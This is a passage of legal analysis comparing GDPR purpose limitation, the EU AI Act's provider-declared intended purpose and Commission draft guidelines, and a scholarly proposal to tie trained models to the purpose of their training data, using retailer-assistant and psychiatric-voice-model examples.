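The effect of unlawful training on later use depends heavily on whether the model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Its parameters contain no searchable records, but information about people may remain "absorbed" in them and be recoverable. Models meant to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, cannot be anonymous. Other models are anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people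 in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even accidentally, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should ask for documentation of how the developer limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify and tested the model against attacks.

Suppose that the AI company trained its model unlawfully on another shop's support chats. The EDPB's three scenarios would then work out as follows.

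If the model still contains personal data and the AI company runs it itself, regulators decide case by case whether the missing legal basis for training also makes the later use unlawful. If the retailer deploys the model as a controller, regulators should consider whether it first assessed where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed if the retailer's own use is riskier, and a retailer that skips it takes a legal risk. However, these checks concern whether the training was lawful, and the EDPB did not ask deployers to keep to the developer's original purpose.

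In the third scenario, the AI company makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If operating the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR does apply to the messages customers type into the assistant, but the unlawful training does not make the retailer's handling of them unlawful. Regulators can still take action over the training.

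This is a sensible result for privacy, because a developer has good reason to prevent its model from leaking people's data. But it does not limit what an anonymised model is used for, which is the gap Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close. A developer could state that it was training a model to translate letters, anonymise it properly and sell it for screening tenants. The original purpose would not restrict the buyer, who would need a purpose for the tenants' data but could choose any purpose the general law allows.

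### Newer European guidance

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the existing rules to private companies that scrape websites for training data or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped. The EDPB adopted them as a draft in July. Comments closed on 30 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The guidelines do not cover an organisation's own data, so they do not apply to the retailer's support chats, but the GDPR still does.

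The draft confirms that scrapers must comply with purpose limitation, but its advice on minimisation is more practical. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider whether synthetic data would be enough, define precise collection criteria, and exclude websites that structurally contain certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping. This partly answers the worry that a broad purpose excludes nothing. A language model developer may have trouble naming a use that its purpose rules out, but it can still explain why it doesn't need data from a forum for people with a particular illness. This restricts the sources of the data without further restricting the model's later uses.

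The EDPB and the European Commission are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentioned the work in a joint opinion in January 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that the guidelines would include practical examples of compliance and would not wait for the EU to finish amending the legislation. In June, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. Companies need this guidance because the provider of an assistant may declare one intended purpose under the AI Act while the retailer that deploys it states another under the GDPR.

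### Agents whose purposes are too broad

The argument that deployment will supply the limit is harder to make for agents, because companies often value them for taking on tasks that nobody specified in advance. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, also divides the work into stages. An organisation needs a clear purpose for the information an agent uses, including information it collects while running. It should not give an agent access to data just because the data might be useful one day. The ICO compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

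The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much information agents should be able to access. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose, perhaps widening its access as it proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents wide access, at least in some contexts, because an agent with more information performs better and can personalise its results. The ICO also thought that more capable agents might find new ways to use personal information on their own, including reusing data that an organisation had collected for another purpose. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, the report is early thinking and not guidance on what the regulator expects.

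In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how public bodies and companies define agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to the idea that an agent's purposes might be "too wide". They argue that an agent's purpose is strictly bounded by its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer writes) and by the tools it has permission to use. If an agent reaches personal data it doesn't need, they say, a developer has failed to set proper access controls, and the agent has not broadened its own purpose. They want regulators to focus on those engineering decisions and to stop describing agents as if they reasoned.

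Part of this disagreement comes from a paraphrase. The phrase "too wide" appears in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May that Osmond and Jego cite. The ICO itself wrote of purposes "being set too broadly", which is something organisations do. It also concluded that an agent's design, including the data and tools it can access, affects how the law applies. The two sides largely agree on who is responsible for excessive access.

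Osmond and Jego are right that permissions are a good place to enforce a limit. If the retailer's assistant has no access to payment histories, it can't misuse them, whatever a customer or manager asks it to do. But permissions are a poor substitute for a purpose. The assistant may need an email tool to confirm refunds, and it can use the same tool and address to send the offer on shoes. Removing the tool would prevent both emails. Whether an email is acceptable depends on why the assistant sends it, and a list of permitted tools doesn't record that.

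The system prompt could tell the assistant to write only about existing orders. Such an instruction is less reliable than withholding a permission, because the model has to interpret it, and the ICO warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or act unexpectedly. Osmond and Jego themselves argue, in criticising the AI Act, that an agent works out its own route to a goal and that its original developer cannot foresee the intermediate steps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt and tools strictly determine the purpose. It also makes it harder to decide who is at fault. Osmond and Jego point out that when a company connects someone else's model to a live database, the company made the decision that matters, not the model's developer.

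The ICO returned to the subject in October 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten developers had changed their data practices and that the ICO's message on agents was that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also published expectations for model developers at the same time. Jameson's *Mind the gap*, which compares the British and EU positions, lists the five topics of these expectations as transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, personal data in models, and special category data, so purpose limitation is not a separate topic.

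Purpose limitation appears only briefly in the call for evidence on agents that the ICO opened on the same day. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, of which eight concern transparency and three concern fairness and purpose limitation together. One of those three asks for real examples of how organisations have assessed whether an agent's new purpose is compatible with the old one. The ICO has been confident that the existing test applies to agents, yet it is still looking for cases where someone has applied it. It also acknowledged that policy alone cannot solve many of the problems agents raise, and that organisations will also need technical solutions. The ICO will use the answers to inform its guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

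## Second view: the provider's declared purpose should decide which AI rules apply

Under the GDPR, a retailer states why it handles its customers' data, and that purpose limits what it may do with the data. Under the AI Act, the vendor that supplies the retailer's AI assistant states what the assistant is for, and that purpose determines which duties come with selling it. The vendor has few duties if the assistant is meant to answer questions about orders, but an assistant meant to rank job applicants is a high-risk AI system, so the Act's main duties apply.

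The Act therefore sorts systems by purpose but lets the provider choose any purpose outside a short list of banned practices. A vendor whose system answers questions about orders may add recruitment next year, however different the two uses are, if it meets the duties for recruitment tools. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test.

### Where "intended purpose" comes from

Luca Bertuzzi explains in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that the concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law. Medical devices show how it normally works. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation determines a device's intended purpose from what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. A wristband sold to help runners pace themselves is a sports gadget, but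 the same wristband sold to detect irregular heartbeats is a medical device and needs clinical evidence. The regulation also sorts devices into classes, largely by purpose. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa, but is in class III if a decision based on it could kill someone.

In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a case under the older medical devices directive, a competitor wanted to stop BioSemi from selling equipment that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. The equipment had no medical certification, and BioSemi said that it was not for medical use. The CJEU held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It was not enough that a doctor could use the equipment for diagnosis.

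This works reasonably well for wristbands because the manufacturer has designed and tested them for their stated purpose, and they can't do much else. A general-purpose AI system has no such limit. Bertuzzi describes the concept as a poor fit for products like ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a vendor sells an assistant only for answering questions about orders, and a manager pastes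 in CVs, this may well be foreseeable misuse.

Only the intended purpose decides the risk class. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and other essential services, and law enforcement. Foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk, but a provider whose system is already high-risk must take it into account when managing risks.

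Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must meet duties such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. High-risk status does not ban the system, but a given use can still be unlawful under data protection or discrimination law.

Annex III is an exhaustive list, and of the retailer's three disputed uses, it includes only the ranking of job applicants. That use changes the support assistant's risk class. Fine-tuning the assistant on old chats and emailing a customer an offer on shoes do not, though both may raise questions under the GDPR.

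### How general-purpose AI upset the design

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for AI that lacked a particular purpose. The Commission assumed that providers would know what their systems were for. The Council of the EU, in which national governments negotiate legislation, tried to fill this gap. In the text it agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it proposed extending the high-risk requirements, in an adapted form, to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes.

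But the same text let a provider escape those requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to prevent more. A strict reading of the good-faith condition would have left little of the exemption, because anyone who sells a chatbot that can read a CV has some reason to expect that a customer will paste one in, while a lenient reading would have let a provider avoid the requirements by adding a sentence to its instructions.

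The final Act dropped this arrangement. It kept purpose as the test for systems and added a chapter on general-purpose models that does not depend on purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose, which is that its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video.

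A second tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the models. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers in this tier must notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

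Neither tier depends on what the provider says the model is for. The provider has to record the model's intended tasks and its acceptable use policy, but only as documentation. The AI company behind the retailer's assistant has the same duties whether customers use its model to find parcels or to choose staff.

This deals with the model, but a chat assistant or an office copilot is a system, and the rules for systems still depend on an intended purpose. When the Act became law in 2024, nobody had settled what the intended purpose of such a product was.

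### Two readings before the guidelines

Lawyers were already arguing about this when Bertuzzi's article appeared in January 2025. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, thought providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing one. On that reading, a general-purpose assistant is not high-risk just because someone could rank applicants with it, and most of the responsibility falls on the company that uses it that way. Savova accepted that the argument fails if the provider's documentation refers to high-risk uses.

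Regulators might reply that a provider whose acceptable use policy allows hiring has acknowledged hiring as a function of the system. CEE Legal Matters points to some support for this in the Act's provisions on supervision, which refer to general-purpose systems that deployers can use for at least one high-risk purpose. Some providers banned high-risk uses in their licences before the question was settled.

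In its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), the law firm White & Case found a related gap in the definition of foreseeable misuse. The definition relies on an intended purpose, but the firm found no explanation of whether the intention is the provider's, the deployer's or somebody else's. Article 3(12) refers to the provider, which seems to answer the question except when a deployer starts using the system for something new.

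### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission gave its own interpretation on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and systems with several purposes.

The first concerns providers whose materials present a system as suitable for a broad range of settings and tasks, and neither limit its use consistently nor exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, so the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

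The second concerns contradictions between a provider's stated exclusions and its other materials. A provider can't avoid high-risk status by saying, for example in its terms of service, that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote them. Limits on use must appear clearly, concretely and coherently in all the materials. A vendor has not excluded recruitment if its contract forbids that use but its website shows a personnel manager with a shortlist of candidates.

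Paragraph 12 goes further than Savova's reading, because a provider that says nothing may end up with a high-risk system. It also discourages vagueness. A controller that words its purpose broadly under the GDPR gains room for later uses unless a regulator objects, whereas a provider that describes its assistant as good for everything takes on the duties for the riskiest things it might do. The easiest response is to state what the product is not for everywhere the provider describes it.

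The draft treats foreseeability somewhat inconsistently. Paragraph 10 repeats that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability as a reason to bring a use inside it. The two paragraphs are consistent only if the intended purpose depends entirely on how the provider presents the system. A foreseeable hiring use is then misuse if the provider has consistently ruled hiring out, but part of the purpose if the provider has presented the system as suitable for any office task. Elsewhere the European Commission says that a tool for comparing tender offers does not become high-risk just because it could in theory be used to select a self-employed person. The tool's declared purpose is narrow, so its other possible uses don't make it high-risk.

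Paragraph 12 of the draft also lists contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the definition in Article 3(12) does not name, although they might count as "statements". A provider could challenge the idea that it intends every use it fails to exclude, and the Commission accepts that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the draft (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*).

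Consultation on the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. The Commission had apparently not published it by early December.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

The provider's declaration settles the class of the system when it goes on sale. Article 25 deals with what happens if somebody else changes the system or its purpose afterwards. Under Article 25(1), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, in any of three circumstances:

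- (a) it puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- (b) it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- (c) it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was *not* high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. Normally it must cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out these duties in 2026. But they do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

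Under a similar rule in medical device law, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes over the manufacturer's obligations. Changing a device's purpose usually takes some effort, such as a new label or sales campaign, but a manager can change the purpose of a general-purpose assistant by typing a request.

### The hiring case with two vendors

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule probably doesn't stop the retailer's manager from asking the assistant to rank job applicants, but ranking clearly falls within Annex III of the AI Act. The draft guidelines list ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

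The retailer almost certainly cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls a filter. It covers systems that would otherwise be high-risk but only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. In the draft's recruitment examples, an assistant that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or files the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it may qualify. An assistant that ranks candidates does not, because it makes a judgment about them. The filter also excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, and ranking applicants on their CVs almost certainly does that. Keeping a human in charge does not change the system's classification.

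Suppose first that the vendor's instructions, contract, website and sales demonstrations all describe an assistant for order questions and rule out recruitment. The vendor has then sold a system that is not high-risk. If the retailer has modified the system's intended purpose, Article 25(1)(c) makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

It is unclear whether one manager's request amounts to a modification. CEE Legal Matters discusses almost the same case, in which Microsoft hypothetically bans the use of Copilot to screen CVs and an employee does it anyway. It asks whether the employer could become a provider without its management knowing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called the provisions a potential "massive time bomb". A rejected applicant might discover the use of Copilot through a data access request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide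 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company more plausibly modifies a system's purpose when it adopts an off-purpose use, for example by giving managers a standard prompt for ranking CVs or by tolerating the practice once it knows about it. If every off-purpose request counted as a modification, almost nothing would still count as misuse by deployers, at least for the uses listed in Annex III. If only resale or technical reconfiguration counted, a company could rank every applicant with an order assistant for years and remain an ordinary deployer. The Act does not explicitly make adoption the test. In a footnote to its draft, the Commission promises separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was working on them. They do not seem to have appeared yet.

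If the retailer does become the provider, it will struggle to comply. It would have to document and manage the risks of a system whose model it did not train and can't inspect. The vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk use, so it owes the retailer no documentation, test access or other cooperation under Article 25(2). The Act does not forbid the new use, but in practice a company like this would have to stop ranking applicants with the assistant, or buy a tool that a vendor sells for recruitment.

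Suppose the vendor advertises an assistant for "every task in your business" and shows it shortlisting job candidates, but its terms of service forbid high-risk uses. Despite that ban, the assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12 from the day it goes on sale. The vendor must meet the provider's duties even if no customer ever uses the assistant for hiring, because the test is its intended use.

Article 25(1)(c) then doesn't apply, since it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The vendor remains the provider and the retailer remains the deployer, even after the manager's request. The retailer must still follow the vendor's instructions, arrange competent human oversight and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the vendor's instructions also forbid using the assistant for hiring, the retailer may be breaking them, but the vendor can't use that contradictory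 clause to lower the assistant's risk class.

If the retailer gives this second assistant its own brand name, Article 25(1)(a), read literally, could make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only uses the assistant to answer questions about parcels. The article applies to anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system, unless their contract leaves the duties with the vendor. A retailer that wants a branded chatbot therefore has a reason to choose the first vendor, or at least to check the second vendor's brochure carefully.

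### Does the user define the purpose?

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) addresses whether tools such as Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey are automatically high-risk because a user can apply them to anything, a question the law firm's clients often ask. DLA Piper replies that the user determines the specific use, so the user defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

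That is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and paragraph 77 of the draft says that the intended use is identical to the purpose as the provider defines it. If users defined the purpose, providers could not classify a general-purpose system before selling it, although they have to.

DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but concedes that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. A provider can rebut the presumption only by excluding those uses clearly and coherently in all its documents, which the firm thinks "may set a high bar". It adds that many providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, so they may be unable to rely on an exclusion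 in their terms of service.

With that concession, the firm's position is fairly close to the Commission's. The user's purpose decides which rules apply once the provider has successfully narrowed its own, as the first vendor did. For the second vendor, the opening claim is wrong if paragraph 12 is kept. The disagreement matters commercially because a provider that accepts the opening claim and ignores the concession will leave its marketing unchanged and expect its customers to take on the duties.

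The firm similarly describes the draft's test for recruitment tools as the system's impact on individuals in a specific deployment "rather than the system's stated purpose". The test does include whether a tool materially influences decisions, but it applies to the tasks the provider intends the system to perform. Under paragraph 70, the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III.

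### Whether providers can choose their own risk class

If a provider's own documents determine the class, the provider can choose the class by how it words them. A group of researchers convened by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, raised this objection while the Act was still under negotiation. In *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act* (2023), they argued that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The duties would then fall on smaller companies further down the chain, such as the retailer with the first vendor, which lack the access and resources to deal with the risks.

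The provider also decides whether the system's intended purpose includes a use in Annex III and, if so, whether the filter exempts it. Nobody has to approve either decision before the system goes on sale.

The draft answers the first half of the objection mainly in paragraph 12, under which a disclaimer no longer works if the marketing contradicts it. To police self-assessment, the European Commission relies on records and penalties. A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasons, including why the system does no profiling, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to a market surveillance authority on request. These national authorities, which supervise products on sale, can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. Under the draft, providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting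 a recruitment system into harmless-looking modules. If the parts together shape a decision about a candidate, they count as one system, and the same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The reply is strong against a provider that wants to advertise its product for hiring while disclaiming that use, but much weaker against one that consistently excludes hiring and sells an identical product. Paragraph 12 calls for the provider to *describe* its limits but does not say it must build them in. The assistant can still rank candidates, and the vendor may suspect that some customers will try. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says agent platforms should exclude sensitive uses by technical means as well as by contract. Under such a rule, the first vendor's assistant would at least decline to rank the CVs.

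On the other hand, the system is partly meant to let providers choose. A vendor that gives up recruitment customers, removes the demonstrations and tells every buyer that the product is not for hiring has sacrificed some business for its lower risk class, and buyers know that hiring is excluded. Savova told CEE Legal Matters that the most advanced corporate users of AI were already looking at acceptable use policies when negotiating licences. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing could imagine providers competing on how widely they allow customers to use their systems. If that happens, declared purposes will matter commercially, although mainly in the eight areas that Annex III covers.

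Bertuzzi also raises a case that paragraph 12 does not clearly resolve. A provider might forbid CV screening in general but allow it for a few valuable clients. One could say that the provider now offers two systems with different purposes, only one of them high-risk, or that the exception shows the general exclusion to be inconsistent. The first interpretation seems fairer to the other customers, but it would also let a provider sell one model under several risk classes by varying the paperwork.

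### The delayed dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards providers were supposed to follow were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once standards and guidance were available, but CERRE notes that the Parliament and Council settled on fixed dates.

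The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The company that trained the model behind the retailer's assistant therefore has duties under the Act that do not depend on the model's purpose. If a manager uses the assistant to rank applicants, that cannot yet make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, but the GDPR and discrimination law already apply to the ranking.

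The Act also exempts some older systems from the high-risk rules. In the version the draft guidelines describe, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Vendors of AI assistants often replace the underlying model within months, so whether the rules cover an older assistant may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

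## Third view: a declared purpose should bind the trained model

The GDPR attaches a purpose to personal data, and the AI Act attaches one to a system when a provider puts it on sale. The trained model comes between the data and the system, and if its parameters contain no personal data, neither law makes a buyer keep to the purpose for which the developer trained it.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to change this. They call their proposal purpose limitation for models and set it out in a 2024 article in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation and a 2025 article in the International Journal of Law and Information Technology.

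### How a medical model could reach an insurer

In their main example, psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and medical records to a research group at a university hospital to help improve diagnosis. The group anonymises the material and trains a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech, using methods that keep the patients' personal data out of the model's parameters. It then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline to assess the risk of insuring each applicant.

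Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, an updated German version of the 2024 article, divide this kind of chain into three steps. In the hospital's case they would work out like this:

1. The hospital collects the recordings and trains the model. The GDPR applies while the recordings identify patients, and the hospital has a proper purpose, which is to improve psychiatric diagnosis and treatment.
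2. The hospital stores the finished model and sells it. If the parameters are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to this step, so the hospital needs no legal basis for the sale and the compatibility test never comes up.
3. The insurer applies the model to a caller. The GDPR applies again, because the caller's voice and the prediction about their health are personal data. But the insurer only has to justify its own purpose, and nothing ties that to the purpose for which the patients volunteered.

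The original purpose is lost at the second step, and the people affected can't restore it. The patients have rights over their own data, but the insurer holds none of it. Callers took no part in the study, though they have rights over their own data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that applicants often have to consent to the analysis or be turned down. Consent under such pressure may well be invalid, but someone would have to notice and challenge it. That becomes harder if the insurer builds the voice model into a larger system that outputs only a risk score and never records a diagnosis.

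The hospital could also give the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. It is doubtful that the hospital could anonymise voice recordings, because a voice can identify its speaker, but it could share other health data this way. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a British research database that shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. The general worry also has a basis in current practice. According to *AI models*, heise online's interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, one company already offers employers software that recognises depressed job applicants by their voice.

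Much of this depends on whether the parameters are anonymous. The German digital policy association D64 (2025) argued that providers of language models can't convincingly prove anonymity, so the law must treat their models as processing personal data. Selling such a model would then need a legal basis and a compatible purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't think this would be enough. On their reading of the GDPR, a company that buys personal data starts new processing on its own legal basis, and the seller's purpose does not bind it. Funta and Kohlenz read the regulation more strictly and would still compare the new use with the purpose of the original collection. On either reading, though, better anonymisation would take the model outside the GDPR again, so a hospital would be freer to sell the model if it protected its patients' privacy better.

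The AI Act deals with the insurer's use but not with the sale. Annex III includes systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, so a provider that intends the model for this will have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. Its data governance will have to cover the original purpose of collecting any personal data in the training set. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that this is only a transparency requirement. A provider can record that the data came from psychiatric research and still sell the system to insurers.

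### Two rules and three aims

The proposal has two rules. The first allows an organisation to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The second allows it to train a model on a dataset only if it can prove the original purpose of collection and if the model's training and use follow that purpose. The first rule would prohibit the sale to the insurer and the insurer's use of a copy obtained elsewhere. The second would stop the insurer from training its own model on the recordings.

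Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's wording varies. On their project page, they require only that the dataset's purpose be compatible with the model's, which sounds more like the GDPR. In their German article, they also leave room for an incompatible use if some supervisory mechanism is involved in the decision. These versions are easier to comply with than the original definitions, but they bring back the question of how close two purposes have to be.

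The second rule applies from the moment of training and doesn't restrict anonymised data as such. Ruschemeier told heise online that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data, because legislators in a liberal society have to justify a restriction by a risk of harm, which anonymised data do not generally pose. The hospital could still pass on its recordings, but the recipient would need to know their history before training anything on them.

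For the retailer, the proposal would close the gap that anonymisation leaves in the GDPR. A vendor could not buy anonymised support chats and train a general-purpose model on them, because the customers wrote in about their orders. If the model behind the assistant had customer support as its purpose, using it to rank job applicants would break the first rule, whether or not the retailer had modified the assistant's intended purpose under the AI Act. The offer on shoes is harder to deal with, because writing to customers about shoes is very similar to writing to them about parcels, and a purpose that covers a whole model is probably too coarse to distinguish them.

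Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the proposal three aims. The first is to make whoever reuses, modifies or passes on a model accountable for keeping to its purpose. The second is to let authorities supervise models, including those that contain no personal data. The third is to give authorities an overview of existing models, which they currently lack.

The proposal's third aim, limiting harm, departs furthest from data protection. The GDPR's rule protects the people whose data an organisation holds, whereas the proposal is mainly meant to protect everyone else, such as callers to the insurer's hotline. It is also meant to protect public trust in research. If patients learn that an insurer is using a model made from their recordings, fewer may volunteer for the next study, even if no recordings have leaked.

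### Holding a model as a form of power

An organisation with the voice model can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice it can record. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard this ability as a form of power over people, even before the organisation uses it. They want the law to control who may hold a model and for what purpose, not only to offer remedies to people after someone has used it on them.

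They give practical reasons for intervening so early. Each harm may be small, so few people will sue, and a rejected applicant usually can't prove that a particular model contributed to the decision. In their German article, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier draw a comparison with environmental law, which tries to limit risks from large and powerful organisations before damage occurs. The more people a secondary use could affect, and the more important the interests at stake, the stronger the case for tying a model to its original purpose.

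This is a good argument about the voice model, which performs a single, sensitive task, but it is harder to say which other models it should cover. A translation model also gives its owner an ability that others lack, and almost any model has some harmful use. The principle of proportionality is supposed to set the limit, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier weigh benefits and harms by assuming that AI's benefits to society are still speculative in most fields while its harms are proven. Their own example doesn't fit that assumption very well, since they accept that the voice model could help patients.

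Binding one model takes away the insurer's power only if the insurer can't get the same ability elsewhere. It might collect recordings from its own customers, with their consent to risk assessment, and train a model for that purpose. The two rules would not obviously forbid this, because the purposes would match. Something else, such as discrimination law or an official list of permitted purposes, would have to rule out the purpose itself. Purpose limitation would still uphold the promise made to the hospital's patients, which has some value, but it would not necessarily protect the callers.

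### Controls from training to release

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a tiered procedure, with more duties for models that could do more harm:

1. Before training, the developer traces the data back to the purpose of their original collection and checks that its own purpose is compatible. This is what they call "backward accountability". It applies to anonymised data too, however many organisations have handled them since.
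2. The developer also assesses how others might use the finished model, including in ways it does not intend.
3. If it finds high-risk secondary uses, it registers the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database.
4. If the developer of a registered model wants to release it openly, it has to wait for the authority's decision. The authority can allow the release or require hosted access, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets others send queries to it.

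A model would normally need registration if somebody could use it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act, if it could cause systemic risks under the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), or if it could affect large numbers of people, for instance as part of office software. Powerful open-source models would also need registration. The hospital would have to register the voice model because an employer or insurer *could* use it, even if the hospital intended it only for doctors. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a possible use outside the provider's declared purpose does not change a system's class.

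The first of these duties has a weaker parallel in existing law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data Protection And Training AI Models* (2024) summarizes the EDPB's 2024 opinion as requiring deployers to assess whether the models they use were developed lawfully. If the insurer used the hospital's model, the model would pass that check, because the patients agreed to the research and the training was lawful. Backward accountability would require the insurer to ask what the patients had agreed to.

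Hosted access gives the developer more practical control than the other measures do. The hospital could let other clinics use the voice model, refuse the insurer, and cut off a clinic that started screening its own staff. Independent researchers could still test the model for bias. If the hospital publishes the parameters instead, anyone can keep a copy, and the hospital can't recall them if something goes wrong. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would still allow some open releases. The developer would have to state the purpose and publish any risk assessment along with the model, and that purpose would bind everyone who used, modified or republished the model.

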